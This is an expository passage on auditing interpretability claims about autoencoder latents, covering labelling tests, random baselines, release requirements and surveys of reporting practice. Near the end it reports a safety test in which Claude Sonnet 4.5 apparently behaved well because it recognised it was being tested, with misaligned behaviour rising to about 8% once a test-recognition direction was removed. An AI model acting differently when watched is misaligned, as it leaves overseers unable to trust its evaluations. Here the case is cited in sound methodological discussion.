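| Pattern | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the passages that suggested the label, with no other test | Very little | Whether the label predicts anything |
| Passes on held-out text, fails on other corpora | A label that fits only the passages the labeller read | A real but narrow meaning, several meanings, or an illusion |
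| Passes on held-out text, does not beat random directions | A label unrelated to the latent | Whether this direction differs from many others in the layer |
| Beats random directions, but a network with random weights has equally good latents | The idea that any direction would do | Whether the network learned the pattern or only passed it on from the text |
| Passes every labelling test, but its removal has no effect | A label that is right only by chance or on one corpus | Whether the model ignores the latent or has another path that does the same job |
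| Fails the labelling tests, but its removal does more than the controls | A latent with no influence on the output | What the latent does |
| Its removal does more than the controls, but affects other behaviours equally | Damage that any change of that size would cause | Whether a broader label would be right |
| Passes everything | All the simpler explanations above | Untested kinds of text, and other equally good ways of dividing up the activations |

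### What to run first

When time is short, the auditor should start with quick checks that could invalidate the claim. For example, a careful reading of the paper is enough to tell whether the authors tested the label on the same passages that suggested it.

Recomputing the result with another measure is also quick if the model's outputs are available. Lan and colleagues give an invented example in which a hospital wants to use a model that flags possible heart attacks. Auditors check the data, the prompts and the baselines, and reproduce the main plots. They notice only at the eighth of nine steps that the study measured success solely by the probability of the word "urgent". When they compare the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "non urgent", several of the supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect. In a hurried audit, that check should come near the beginning.

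The next steps are a held-out test with near misses and a comparison with a small set of random directions. Nineteen directions are enough for a p-value of 0.05 if the latent outscores them all. If 30% of random directions can match the latent, the chance that it outscores all 19 is about one in 900. In the invented case, only 6% of random directions match the latent, so it has a 31% chance of outscoring all 19, and a small set would often miss the problem.

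After that, testing the label on one very different corpus will reveal more than testing it on several similar ones. In the invented case, forum posts would have been enough to expose the error in the label, but statutes and judgments would not have exposed it. If the claim is that the model uses the latent, the auditor should begin with the intervention instead, because no label score can support that claim. Interventions can be quick on small models. Each of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's three checks took less than ten minutes on a laptop.

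### What a paper has to release

| Released material | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, layer, autoencoder weights and number of the latent | Recompute the activations |
| Labelling and test passages, with the documents they came from | Look for overlap and near-duplicates |
| Wording of the label, and the grader's instructions and individual answers | Rescore the label with another measure or grader |
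| The random directions, or the code and seed that produced them | Repeat the baseline |
| Number of latents, layers and settings tried, including failures | Correct for selection |
| Tokens changed, length of each change and result for every example | Match the controls and find effects that cancel out |

Noël found that one released autoencoder's explained variance was 0.863 without the special token that opens each text and −3.5 with it. A paper that reports explained variance therefore has to state whether it left that token out.

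An audit also needs the files the code produced, not just the code. Noël corrected an error in how his program sampled latents, but his analysis kept reading the old files. As a result, he compared two samples that had only 7 of 240 latents in common and mistook the difference between them for an effect of corpus size.

### How published work compares

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether published papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to show the claimed cause. One such assumption in activation patching is that the patch does not work through a normally dormant path. Lin and Liu also counted papers that offer a good score, such as a large patching effect, instead of stating their assumptions.

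| Sample | Who coded it | What they read | Section stating the assumptions | Score offered in place of assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 papers | One coder | Abstract and main text | 0 | 5 fully, 3 partly |
| 30 papers | Two coders, independently | Abstract, title and publication details | 0 | 19 or 26, depending on how disagreements are settled |
| 20 of those 30 | One of the authors | Abstract | 0 | 16 |

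Six of the ten papers in the first sample discussed some of their assumptions, and the other four discussed none. None of the ten contained a test designed to disprove its causal claim, although three examined how sensitive their conclusions were.

The figure of 0 out of 30 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a coder who reads only the abstract cannot find a section in the main text. The evidence comes from the ten papers whose main text the coder searched, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately. They acknowledge that their sample cannot show how common the practice is.

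The two coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it used a score in their place. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact counts are unreliable. The audits did not record whether papers used random baselines.

Noël checked a narrower point in five papers that remove single latents and measure the effect, namely whether they report which token position they used. One reported using a single hand-picked token, and he found no position stated in the other four. He stresses that this is evidence about what the authors reported, since they may have used controls they did not describe. His own earlier draft also omitted the position.

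In their survey, Barez and colleagues list missing baselines and cherry-picking among the field's main problems. They write that researchers often report carefully chosen examples or tasks on which a method does well, and leave out its failures and how much of the behaviour it covers. They also find that many papers don't compare a method with simple alternatives such as random activations, single neurons or purely behavioural tests. They do not estimate how many papers have these faults.

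They propose judging interpretability work on five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness is how well a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions. Completeness is how much of the behaviour an explanation accounts for. Stability is whether the result survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase. Causal validity is whether the identified components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it. Human interpretability is whether people who read the explanation get better at predicting or repairing the model.

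Necessity is the share of performance lost when the invented latent is removed, which is 1 − 0.84/0.91 = 0.08, compared with 0.01 for the average control. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all the behaviours tested. Removing the latent lowers performance by 7 points on legal duties and 6 on other rules, so specificity is 7/13, or 0.54, barely above the 0.5 that two equal effects would give. The audit did not test stability across training runs or whether the label helps people.

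None of the five dimensions is a comparison with chance, which Barez and colleagues include in a separate step of their protocol and in their tests of necessity and sufficiency. A paper that reported only the five sets of scores could therefore lack a random baseline. Barez and colleagues describe their framework as a starting point and warn that its thresholds may be arbitrary and that a full evaluation could require too many resources for large studies.

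### The case for lighter standards

Few exploratory projects could run all these tests, and some researchers think that requiring them too early would do harm. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recommend letting curiosity guide exploratory work for a fixed period. At the end, researchers should show that their insight helps with some objective task, which they may choose after exploring. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a research direction is promising.

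Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, gives such tasks an even smaller role. According to Nanda and colleagues, he finds them useful for confirming a result but not very helpful during the research.

Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026), like the May edition, asks readers to treat its exploratory results as they would a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) makes the related point that finished studies need not test every way a finding might fail to carry over to other models.

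Nanda and colleagues also treat success on a practical task as evidence in its own right. Their main example is a safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised it was being tested. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

A result like this is better evidence that a method is useful than any label score. It is weaker evidence about what the direction represents, because a vector that made the model generally erratic could also raise the rate. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help distinguish general disruption from an effect specific to the direction.

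Practical tasks need baselines too. If a law firm used latent 4,017 to find obligations in contracts, it would have to compare the results to a simple search for "shall" and "must". Nanda and colleagues advise trying the simplest methods first and consider baselines crucial for any paper that offers a new method. They also warn that a task can be misleading, as when a lie detector does well on a benchmark only because it catches explicit admissions. Lan and colleagues add that someone still has to define what counts as success and check that the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the method.

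Lee and colleagues are stricter about interpretability results used to evaluate a model, which they argue must be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour. Exploratory claims can still meet a lighter standard because they are used differently. As a note for other researchers, "latent 4,017 may respond to legal obligations" needs only the 15 passages, the number of latents searched and a statement that nobody has tested the label. A company that wants to use the latent to check its contracts needs the full audit.

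The warning could get lost if someone cites the note without the word "may" and a later paper builds on the claim as if it were established. Whoever first relies on an exploratory result should therefore run the missing tests or repeat the warning.
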